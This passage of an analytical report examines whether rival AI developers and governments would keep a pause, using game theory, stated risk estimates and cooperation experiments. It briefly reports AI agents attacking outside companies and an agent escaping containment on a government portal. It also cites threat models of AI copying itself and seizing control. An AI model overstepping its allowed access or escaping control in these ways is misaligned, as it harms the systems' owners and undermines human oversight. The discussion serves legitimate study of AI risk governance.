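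Developers that each claim to be the safest can't all be right. One of them may be, since companies probably do differ in how careful they are, but a claim that nearly every competitor makes about itself is poor evidence for any of them. Anthropic now uses similar reasoning to argue against pausing alone, saying that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. A rival that thought Anthropic's protections were among the weakest could make the same argument.

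Two developers who each see a 40 percent risk of disaster from their own system and a 70 percent risk from the other's will both race if each expects the other to race. Each thinks the overall chance of disaster is 55 percent, but if both systems actually carry a 70 percent risk, the true chance is 70 percent. Their distrust also makes a pause harder to reach. Each should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 36 percent likely to pause too. If each thought the other's system was as safe as its own, 12 percent would be enough.

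Even so, both developers are in an assurance game. Each expects a payoff of −47.1 from racing and 0 from a mutual pause, so they could agree to stop without settling which of them is more careful.

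## What do developers, governments and experts believe about the risk?

During 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. It is harder to establish how dangerous they think AI is, because they rarely give a probability and they are speaking to investors, regulators and their own staff as well as their rivals.

### Limits, pacing and pauses

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need adequate safeguards before each increase in ability, and that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

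The yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. It comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had made a similar call a week earlier, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures for the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity (lower is better). The loss was about 0.99 for the 2022 model GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone.

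Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures. He objected that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores can't be compared, and that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and which he thinks may be more dangerous.

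Both companies accept the idea of a limit but disagree about how to measure it. That disagreement would fit an assurance game, in which each needs to see that the other is holding back, but it would also fit a company hoping for the talks to fail.

Amodei wants the law to block companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

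A person can reject a pause and still think a race is very dangerous. In September 2025 Amodei told an Axios conference that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Suppose he thinks a race carries that risk but careful development by everyone would carry only 2 percent. Suppose also that his payoffs are the ones used earlier (10 for winning, −4 for losing and −90 for disaster). With even odds of winning, a mutual race is worth −20.25 to him, a mutual pause 0 and careful development 1.14. He would prefer careful development to a pause as long as he thought it could bring the risk below about 3.2 percent.

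Amodei has also changed his mind about what a delay would achieve. In 2023 he thought calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. By September 2026 he thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He was also more worried, partly because AI was speeding up its own development and partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies that summer. His call to slow down is therefore evidence that he sees more benefit in delay as well as more risk.

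Altman and Elon Musk both backed that call, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more suspicious and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Pacing does suit a leader. In the example with a 2 percent risk, a company with an 80 percent chance of winning values careful development at 5.3, while a rival with a 20 percent chance values it at −3.0. But at a 25 percent risk the same rival values a race at −23.4, so it also has good reason to want pacing if it believes the danger is that large. Anthropic would therefore have reason to propose pacing whether its motive was commercial or a sincere fear of the danger.

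At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes the two men as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. If Hassabis's answer was sincere, he prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race, which rules out deadlock. But his answer doesn't show whether he would keep to the pause if he could break it unnoticed and win. If he would, he is in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

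### What employees say

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes its central request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories aren't asking any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they don't want a pause.

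The statement is good evidence that many people inside these companies worry about AI that designs its own successors and think nobody could yet verify a slowdown, but it gives no probability. A copy of the list from the same day, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 are anonymous. People who sign anonymously gain no public credit, which makes it more likely that they mean it. But the signatories chose themselves, so the list doesn't show what their colleagues think.

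By November some employees had gone further. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, relays an Axios report that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Some questioned whether to train new models at all. Axios based its report on more than two dozen sources. These employees know the systems better than almost anyone, but they don't decide what their companies do.

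### What the companies have given up

Actions that put a developer at a disadvantage are better evidence of its beliefs than statements. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at what they called a real competitive cost.

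How much such a delay reveals about a company's beliefs depends on how far it lowers the company's chance of winning. Suppose it lowers that chance from 50 to 45 percent, with the same payoffs as before. A company that puts the risk from every system at 20 percent gains from the delay if it cuts the risk from the company's own system to below 18.8 percent, a reduction of about a sixteenth. A company that puts the risk at 2 percent gains only if the delay cuts it to below about 0.5 percent, a reduction of about three quarters. A delay that lowers the chance of winning this much is therefore much easier to explain if the company is worried.

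An outsider would learn almost nothing from a delay that hardly affects the chance of winning. Anthropic's current products stayed on sale, and the delay was partly meant to protect the model from theft, which a company might want for commercial reasons. The company had also sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement, so it had investors and regulators to reassure. Even so, six weeks without pretraining is more than most companies have publicly given up for safety.

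OpenAI's record on safety is mixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman postponed selling shares to the public until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the summer's attacks.

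### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI could threaten humanity. Xi Jinping was more cautious when he visited Washington in September 2026, and said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' official texts. Neither mentions slowing down, and they are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

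American policy is roughly what one would expect from a government that sees little danger. On September 29 Trump brought the heads of the leading companies to the White House to sign a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu summarizes the accord as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only a start.

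The administration's other argument does not depend on how large the risk is. In *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Axios quoted a Treasury official as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An official could believe this whether they put the risk at zero or at 20 percent.

China's official documents discuss loss of control more openly. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, warns that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Yet the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promotes rapid use of AI and aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. The two policies are compatible if officials think that today's systems are safe enough to use widely and that the danger will come from much more powerful ones.

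Xi's phrase is also ambiguous. A government that censors its internet has reasons to want controllable AI that have nothing to do with extinction, and "human control" could refer to those reasons as well as to the risk of extinction. None of these texts gives an estimate of q. But if both leaders mean what they say, the American government is less worried than the Chinese government. In the earlier examples, the less worried player decides whether a pause can hold, so an agreement would depend at least as much on persuading the American government of the danger as on trusting the Chinese government.

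### What experts estimate

Researchers have been more willing than governments to give numerical estimates of the risk. In late 2023, for the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their answers therefore don't reflect the events of 2026.

Different respondents received different versions of the question about catastrophe. One version asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 percent. Another asked for the probability of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The median was 10 percent, although the first version already covers this outcome. So the wording alone can double the typical answer. Individual answers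 vary much more. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute has found larger gaps. In its 2022 tournament, the median specialist in AI risk put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38 percent. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. After weeks of discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

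Ignorance of each other's arguments can't explain much of that gap. The two groups differed more about how the world works, including how fast AI would transform it, than about what would happen in the next few years. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of a broad range of terrible outcomes from AI in that period at about 30 percent, and the worried group put it at about 40 percent. Someone who expects the danger to come in several centuries may see little use in a pause now, even if their long-run estimate is high.

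By the earlier formula, a person who puts the risk at q would keep to a mutual pause only if disaster is at least (1 − q)/q times as bad as winning is good. This table treats each median as if it were q:

| Who | Estimate | How many times worse disaster must be | Game if winning is 10, losing −4 and disaster −90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 2024 study | 0.12% | 832 | Deadlock |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 262 | Deadlock |
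| Specialists in AI risk | 3% | 32 | Deadlock |
| AI researchers, any cause | 5% | 19 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| AI researchers, loss of control | 10% | 9 | On the threshold |
| Worried group in the 2024 study | 20% | 4 | Assurance game |
| Amodei in 2025 | 25% | 3 | Assurance game |

Informed people's beliefs about the risk thus put them in three different games, even if they all have the same values. Different values could move them to a different game. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, everyone except the sceptics and the superforecasters would keep to a pause if they trusted the other side to do the same.

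The comparison is rough because none of these figures is exactly q. The surveys asked for an overall probability, while q is conditional on a race taking place. A researcher who answers 5 percent may think that a race is 50 percent likely and that there is no danger without one, which would make their q 10 percent. The overall figure can also include dangers that would remain during a pause, and those are no reason to hold back. Amodei's "really, really badly" may cover outcomes much milder than extinction.

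Opinion polls are even harder to compare with the thresholds. In a Pew Research Center report published in 2025, 51 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 percent of AI experts. That concern may be about jobs or privacy rather than extinction. The public also doesn't choose when to train a model. Voters can give politicians less to gain from racing, but this could happen without any official becoming more afraid of AI.

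### Racing while warning of disaster

Some people who run AI companies state risks well above 10 percent. In 2024 Musk put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 or 20 percent, and he has continued to build AI. He and others like him may distrust their rivals or think their own systems are safer. They may also value winning more than the example assumes, or not believe the figures they give.

These explanations imply different responses to an agreement. Suppose four developers all state a risk of 20 percent. The second thinks its rival's system carries a 40 percent risk, the third values winning at 30, and the fourth privately puts the risk from either system at 2 percent. Otherwise, they have the usual payoffs.

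| Why the developer races | Would it join a pause if breaking it would be noticed at once? | Would it keep a pause that it could break unnoticed and win? |
|---|---|---|
| It expects its rival to race | Yes (0 against −15.6) | Yes (0 against −10) |
| It thinks it is safer than its rival | Yes (0 against −24.2) | Yes (0 against −10) |
| It values winning more | Yes (0 against −7.6) | No (0 against 6) |
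| It doesn't believe its own figure | No (0 against 1.14) | No (0 against 8) |

A well-monitored pause would therefore expose the last developer, which would look for reasons not to join. The third would join but might resist inspection of its own work, since it would gain by cheating. The first two would give the same answers, but winning rather than losing is worth 28.4 to the one that thinks it is safer and 11.2 to the one that only expects its rival to race. If outside evaluators found their systems equally risky, the developer that had thought itself safer should become more willing to give up speed, while the other should carry on as before.

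Nobody has yet offered the companies such a pause, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which a company planning to cheat would be reluctant to do. The White House accord calls for outside evaluators at all six companies, but it is only morally binding, so signing it reveals little about a company. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays on limits don't mention outside checks. The third and fourth rows would predict that omission, though the essays are first proposals and may be incomplete.

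Amodei's statements fit several rows. His claim that a pause is infeasible concerns trust, his fear of an authoritarian victory concerns the payoff from losing, and his hope that careful developers can make the risk very small concerns safety. An outsider could learn more from what he would accept if one of these obstacles disappeared, for instance if China agreed to inspections.

Private records would help to show whether leaders believe the figures they give in public. The warning of existential risk in Anthropic's share prospectus is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies list unlikely dangers in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits. Internal forecasts, or minutes of a meeting where leaders decided whether to delay a model, would be better evidence. Lawsuits have already made public what OpenAI's founders wrote to each other in 2015 and 2016, and comparable documents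 from 2026 would show whether executives used the same numbers in private.

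## Do people in experiments cooperate when a shared disaster is likely?

An experimenter can set the chance of disaster, tell every player what it is and see how they respond. Most of the relevant experiments are about climate change. Players decide how much of their own money to give up to prevent a loss to their whole group, much as rival developers decide how much speed to give up for safety.

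### When the chance of disaster rises

Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the best known of these experiments, *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Each student in a group of six received €40. In each of ten rounds they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to one another. If the account reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability they had known from the start. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities:

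| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each player's payoff if all pay €20 | Expected payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of disaster was 10 percent, the players were in deadlock, since all of them did better if nobody paid. At 90 percent they faced something close to an assurance game. A player whose five partners had each paid €20 would expect to keep €4 by paying nothing and €20 by paying a fair share, but paying was a waste if the others didn't. Cooperation rose with the risk, as the models predict, but half the groups still failed at 90 percent, where success would have left everyone five times better off.

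In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) thinks the main reason was almost surely that the players couldn't communicate. They could also make up for one another's shortfalls in later rounds, so each had a reason to hold back early and hope someone else would pay.

### Promises and unequal wealth

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested the effect of communication in a similar game with 240 students. The chance of loss was 50 percent. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds and put €36 into each group's account. After that, players with equal wealth would each end with €20 if they all paid €2 a round, compared with an expected €17 if nobody paid any more. In half the groups, players could twice announce how much they intended to pay, but the announcements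 were not binding.

| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These differences are uncertain because there were few groups. Even if announcements had no effect, a rise from 2 to 6 would appear by chance about one time in twelve.

In the unequal groups, the computer had made three players pay €4 a round and the other three nothing. The poorer players then had no reason to prefer an equal split of the remaining cost to letting the group fail. In groups that succeeded, the richer players paid more of that cost, so that everyone gave about €20 over the whole game. In groups that failed, the rich gave about €13 on average and the poor about €18. The rich players in successful groups also began earlier, paying €3.17 in the first free round compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. These early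 payments may have reassured the others, but they also brought the target closer.

In climate games, generous players can make up for selfish ones. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that communication kept cooperative players contributing when their group fell behind but had no effect on committed free riders. The paper suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by using existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. This advice doesn't suit an AI race in which a single racer can cause a disaster for everyone.

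### A tipping point that everyone can see

Players in these games knew exactly how much they had to pay, and Barrett's theory explains why this matters so much. When the harm from emissions rises gradually, each country bears the full cost of its own cuts but gets only a small share of the benefit, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there is also a tipping point beyond which everyone suffers a very large loss, and countries know where it is. If they plan to stay just short of it, any country that cheats causes the disaster and suffers from it too. Each country then has a reason to keep to the plan as long as the others do, so the game becomes one of coordination.

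This result holds even when people are uncertain how bad the disaster would be, as long as the expected loss is large enough. But if nobody knows where the tipping point is, cheating a little makes disaster only slightly more likely, so people face a prisoner's dilemma again.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought gave each player €0.05, representing the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players first made non-binding pledges, then chose once how many chips to buy.

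If the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth can buy 15 for €6 and prevent every player, including themselves, from losing €15. If the tipping point could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the chip's ordinary benefit, so a player has no selfish reason to buy a chip for €1. But the chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, so all of them would be better off if everyone bought the €1 chips.

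Eight of ten groups avoided disaster when they knew both the tipping point and the damage. All ten did so when the damage could be anything from €10 to €20. When the tipping point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group avoided disaster, whether or not the players knew the damage. Average contributions fell from about 151 chips to 77.

Players also kept their pledges less often when the tipping point was uncertain. With a known tipping point, 98 percent of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When only the tipping point was uncertain, 82 percent contributed less.

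In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then varied the width of the range. In theory, a player will help the group stay safe only if the last chip is worth at least its €1 price to that player, which requires a range no wider than about 15.8 chips.

| Where the tipping point could be | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
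|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Decides the outcome | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and don't count as a replication. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) provide more independent support in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. In their ten-round game with 240 new players, a wide range also undermined cooperation. When the researchers unexpectedly narrowed the range halfway through to within 10 percent of its midpoint, groups cooperated more but still didn't reliably avoid disaster. Narrowing it to within 30 percent didn't have the same effect.

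AI developers probably face the uncertain version. Nobody knows how capable a hurried system has to be before it escapes control, and another month of testing lowers the risk by some unknown amount. Developers could all agree that a disaster would be terrible and each still skip the extra month of testing. But the problem should be smaller with fewer rivals. In a group of ten, a chip is worth ten times as much to the group as to its buyer, but with two players it would be worth only twice as much. With two rivals, there are therefore fewer precautions that both want but neither would take alone.

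### What the climate games leave out

None of these games has a prize for winning, so a player who refuses to pay saves money but gains no power over the others. As a result, Milinski's game has no prisoner's dilemma when players pay equal shares. Below a 50 percent chance of loss, the group does better if nobody pays, and above it, nobody gains by being the only one to refuse. In an AI race, the temptation to win creates a range of risks at which both sides want a pause but either would break it. Success rates from the climate games are probably too optimistic for AI in this respect.

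The experimenters also told everyone the same probabilities, which removed the disagreements about risk that can keep a worried government and an unworried one from reaching a deal. The students stood to lose €20, an afternoon's earnings, so their choices can't show how a government would behave if it feared extinction or domination by its rival. Governments also have advantages, since they can negotiate for years and inspect each other's facilities, while the students could at most announce their plans. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what makes cooperation easier than about how often real rivals would cooperate.

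### An AI race with real players

The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* does have a prize. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which every further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps, and safe development one step. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then lose everything. That risk rose with the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

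For players who make the same choice in every round, these are the expected payoffs, along with how often the participants actually chose to be unsafe after the first round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 55.8% |
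| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56.4% |

Players behaved almost the same at 60 and 90 percent risk, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment. They played somewhat less safely at 10 percent, but that comparison is weak because it wasn't part of the original plan and the groups played in different months. About 69 percent of the players at 10 percent risk were South African, compared with 23 percent at 60 percent risk. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in behavior was no longer statistically significant.

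The game let players avoid most of the danger, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that danger produces restraint. A player whose rival is always safe can win by being unsafe in a single round. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, doing so carries a 10 percent risk of losing everything and has an expected payoff of about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. Always being safe was therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players could vary their choices. Also, only the winner risked disaster, so the experiment tests the effect of a private danger rather than a shared one.

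The rival's previous choice was a better predictor: a player's odds of choosing to be unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had done so in the round before. People would behave this way in an assurance game. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and it doesn't prove that one choice caused the other. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safely, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis.

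### Races around a table

Strategic role-play is more realistic but lacks this kind of control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between 2020 and 2024. Teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn they negotiate, choose policies and divide their research effort between capability and safety, and they may keep some of their actions secret. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe. Several teams often deploy in the final turn. Each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe, so each additional deployment adds to the danger.

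In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Teams playing companies often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners near the end.

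Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one would not. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leading side to stop it from deploying the technology.

These games are better evidence of how an agreement might fail than of how often it would. The players had nothing real to lose, and a team that waited in the final turn had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. The facilitators had also helped to design the game, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied heavily on the facilitators' memories and had standard written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

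Some teams paused before anyone had reached the most advanced systems and used the time to check that their AI was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that such pauses often prevented a catastrophe, though they think real rivals may be less likely to pause. Teams that left negotiations until the final turns usually failed to find terms both governments would accept.

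## Can accidents and research findings during the race change the game?

Players in laboratory games learn the chance of disaster before they start, but AI developers have to estimate it as they go. They may learn from a model that attacks a computer system without being told to, or from a safety method that works better than researchers expected. Many people who want AI development to slow down hope for a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that gives evidence about the risk of something worse. Whether such an event would restrain anyone depends on what each rival believed beforehand and what it concludes from the event.

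### What one event does to a belief

Suppose a hurried AI system is sure to cause disaster if alignment is hard and sure to be safe if alignment is easy. A player's perceived risk, q, is then the probability it assigns to alignment being hard. Now suppose an AI system does something alarming, and both players think such an event is three times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each player should triple its odds that alignment is hard. A player at 5 percent has odds of 1 to 19, which become 3 to 19, or 13.6 percent. A player at 2 percent has odds of 1 to 49, which become 3 to 49, or 5.8 percent.

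With the usual payoffs (10 for winning, −4 for losing and −90 for disaster), deadlock ends when the probability of disaster reaches about 3.2 percent, and the catastrophe threshold is 10 percent. The first player has therefore moved from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, and the second from deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma. The second would still break a pause if it could do so unnoticed, so without monitoring both still race.

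However, the event has changed what a treaty could achieve. Before the event, the second player expected 1.14 from a mutual race and would have refused even a perfectly monitored pause. It now expects −2.37 and would accept one.

A second event of the same strength would take this player past the threshold too:

| Starting belief | After one event | After two events | Game at the start | After one event | After two events |
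|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.36% | 1.1% | Deadlock | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| 2% | 5.8% | 15.5% | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| 5% | 13.6% | 32.1% | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Assurance game |
| 20% | 42.9% | 69.2% | Assurance game | Assurance game | Assurance game |

The top row is the median estimate of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study. They would need five such events to cross the threshold, and the events would have to be independent, because a second incident with the same cause as the first adds little evidence.

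Treating q as belief in a single hypothesis exaggerates how much one event can change it. Suppose a hurried system would cause disaster half the time if alignment is hard and 1 percent of the time if it is easy. When a player's belief that alignment is hard rises from 5 to 13.6 percent, q rises only from 3.5 to 7.7 percent, which is still below the threshold.

### Good news can reopen a race

Suppose two players each put the risk at 20 percent and are keeping a pause. Researchers then publish a result that is three times as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard. Each player's estimate falls to 7.7 percent, and each now gains by breaking the pause. The same result would lower any estimate between 10 and 25 percent to below the threshold. If both players race, each expects −4.2 by its own estimate, compared with 0 under the pause, so the good news has left both worse off.

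Stafford and colleagues found that a real safety advance can tempt rivals into riskier deployment. Here, a research result can do the same even if the technology hasn't improved. If the result was misleading and the true risk is still 20 percent, the race is actually worth −15.6 to each player.

People may even take an accident as good news. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* says that major industrial accidents tend to follow a string of smaller faults that people learned to ignore because nothing very bad happened at once. Safety specialists call this the normalisation of deviance. A player who sees a 13.6 percent chance that alignment is hard might reason that, if it were, half of all such incidents would have ended in disaster, so a harmless one should halve the odds and bring the chance back down to 7.3 percent. This reasoning is valid only if the system was powerful enough to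 cause a disaster, because a weak system that gets loose and does little damage is no evidence about what a strong one would do.

### What decides whether an event is a warning

In the example, the players saw the same event and interpreted it the same way, but real rivals may not see it at all. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. If a company keeps an incident secret, it may become more worried while its rivals do not, and the rivals won't know that its beliefs have changed.

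Rivals may also disagree about the cause of an incident. A player that blames one careless developer may think the incident only 1.2 times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is not. Its estimate of the probability that alignment is hard then rises from 2 to 2.4 percent, and it stays in deadlock. An incident that several developers suffer independently is harder to dismiss as one developer's carelessness.

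An alarming event can also show how valuable the technology is. Suppose an accident raises a player's risk estimate from 5 to 13.6 percent but also convinces it that winning is worth 20 instead of 10. Its threshold rises to about 18 percent, and it is back in a prisoner's dilemma. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* applies this concern to military AI. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and their General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 percent. A government that saw this would probably want its own robots. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites Sputnik as a shock that changed institutions, but the new institutions, including NASA, existed to help the United States go faster.

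Finally, there has to be time to act. Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere in the summer of 1942, three years before there was a bomb to test, so physicists had time to check his calculations and find that they were flawed. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* points out that people could pass the point of no return without noticing, long before anyone was harmed. The danger may also grow too gradually to produce a single alarming moment. *Q&A*, an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology, introduces a framework for tracking early signs of lost control and reporting them to policymakers, so that policymakers don't have to wait for a dramatic accident.

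The *Warning shots* framework adds that the event should be sudden and vivid, that it should surprise the people who need to change their minds, and that somebody should have a policy ready. Severity alone isn't enough. COVID-19 caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prevent the next pandemic. The framework concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response.

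These conditions concern the public and policymakers in general. *What convincing warning shot* likewise counts a warning as convincing if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development afterwards. But an unenforced pause fails if even one government that can race remains unconvinced.

### Would a disaster short of extinction stop anyone?

Tan predicts that an accident would not stop the race, even if it were what others have called a "Chernobyl moment" for AI, such as a trading agent setting off a worldwide financial collapse or a power-grid system cutting off hospitals to balance the load. States might conclude that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but because of the cancellation effect, they would still try to deploy first. A state that considers itself safer than its rival would hurry even more, because its saviour premium would grow.

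Tan allows one exception, which is that an accident might be bad enough for governments to impose the remedies he recommends. These are deposits and prize-sharing, which do change the payoffs. He also cites work by Growiec and Prettner on a separate effect, in which people who recognise a greater risk of extinction become more impatient and so invest less in preventing it.

The prediction depends on taking the rival's deployment as given, and a public accident can change that. Suppose two players both put the risk at 5 percent. Without monitoring, neither would keep a pause, however much it trusted the other. After one alarming event, both raise their estimate to 13.6 percent, and each should pause if it thinks the other is at least 62 percent likely to do so. After a second event, that threshold falls to 18 percent. Each also has a reason to expect restraint from the other, because it knows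 they both saw the same events.

An accident's effect on the saviour premium depends on who had it. In the earlier example, a developer put the risk from its own system at 40 percent and from its rival's at 70 percent, which made the premium 27. If an accident in its own laboratory raises those estimates to 60 and 75 percent, the premium falls by half, to 13.5. If an accident in the rival's laboratory instead raises them to 45 and 85 percent, the premium rises to 36. A rival's accident can therefore speed up the race, as Tan says, but an accident in its own laboratory should make a developer less sure that it is the one to trust.

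### Waiting for the evidence

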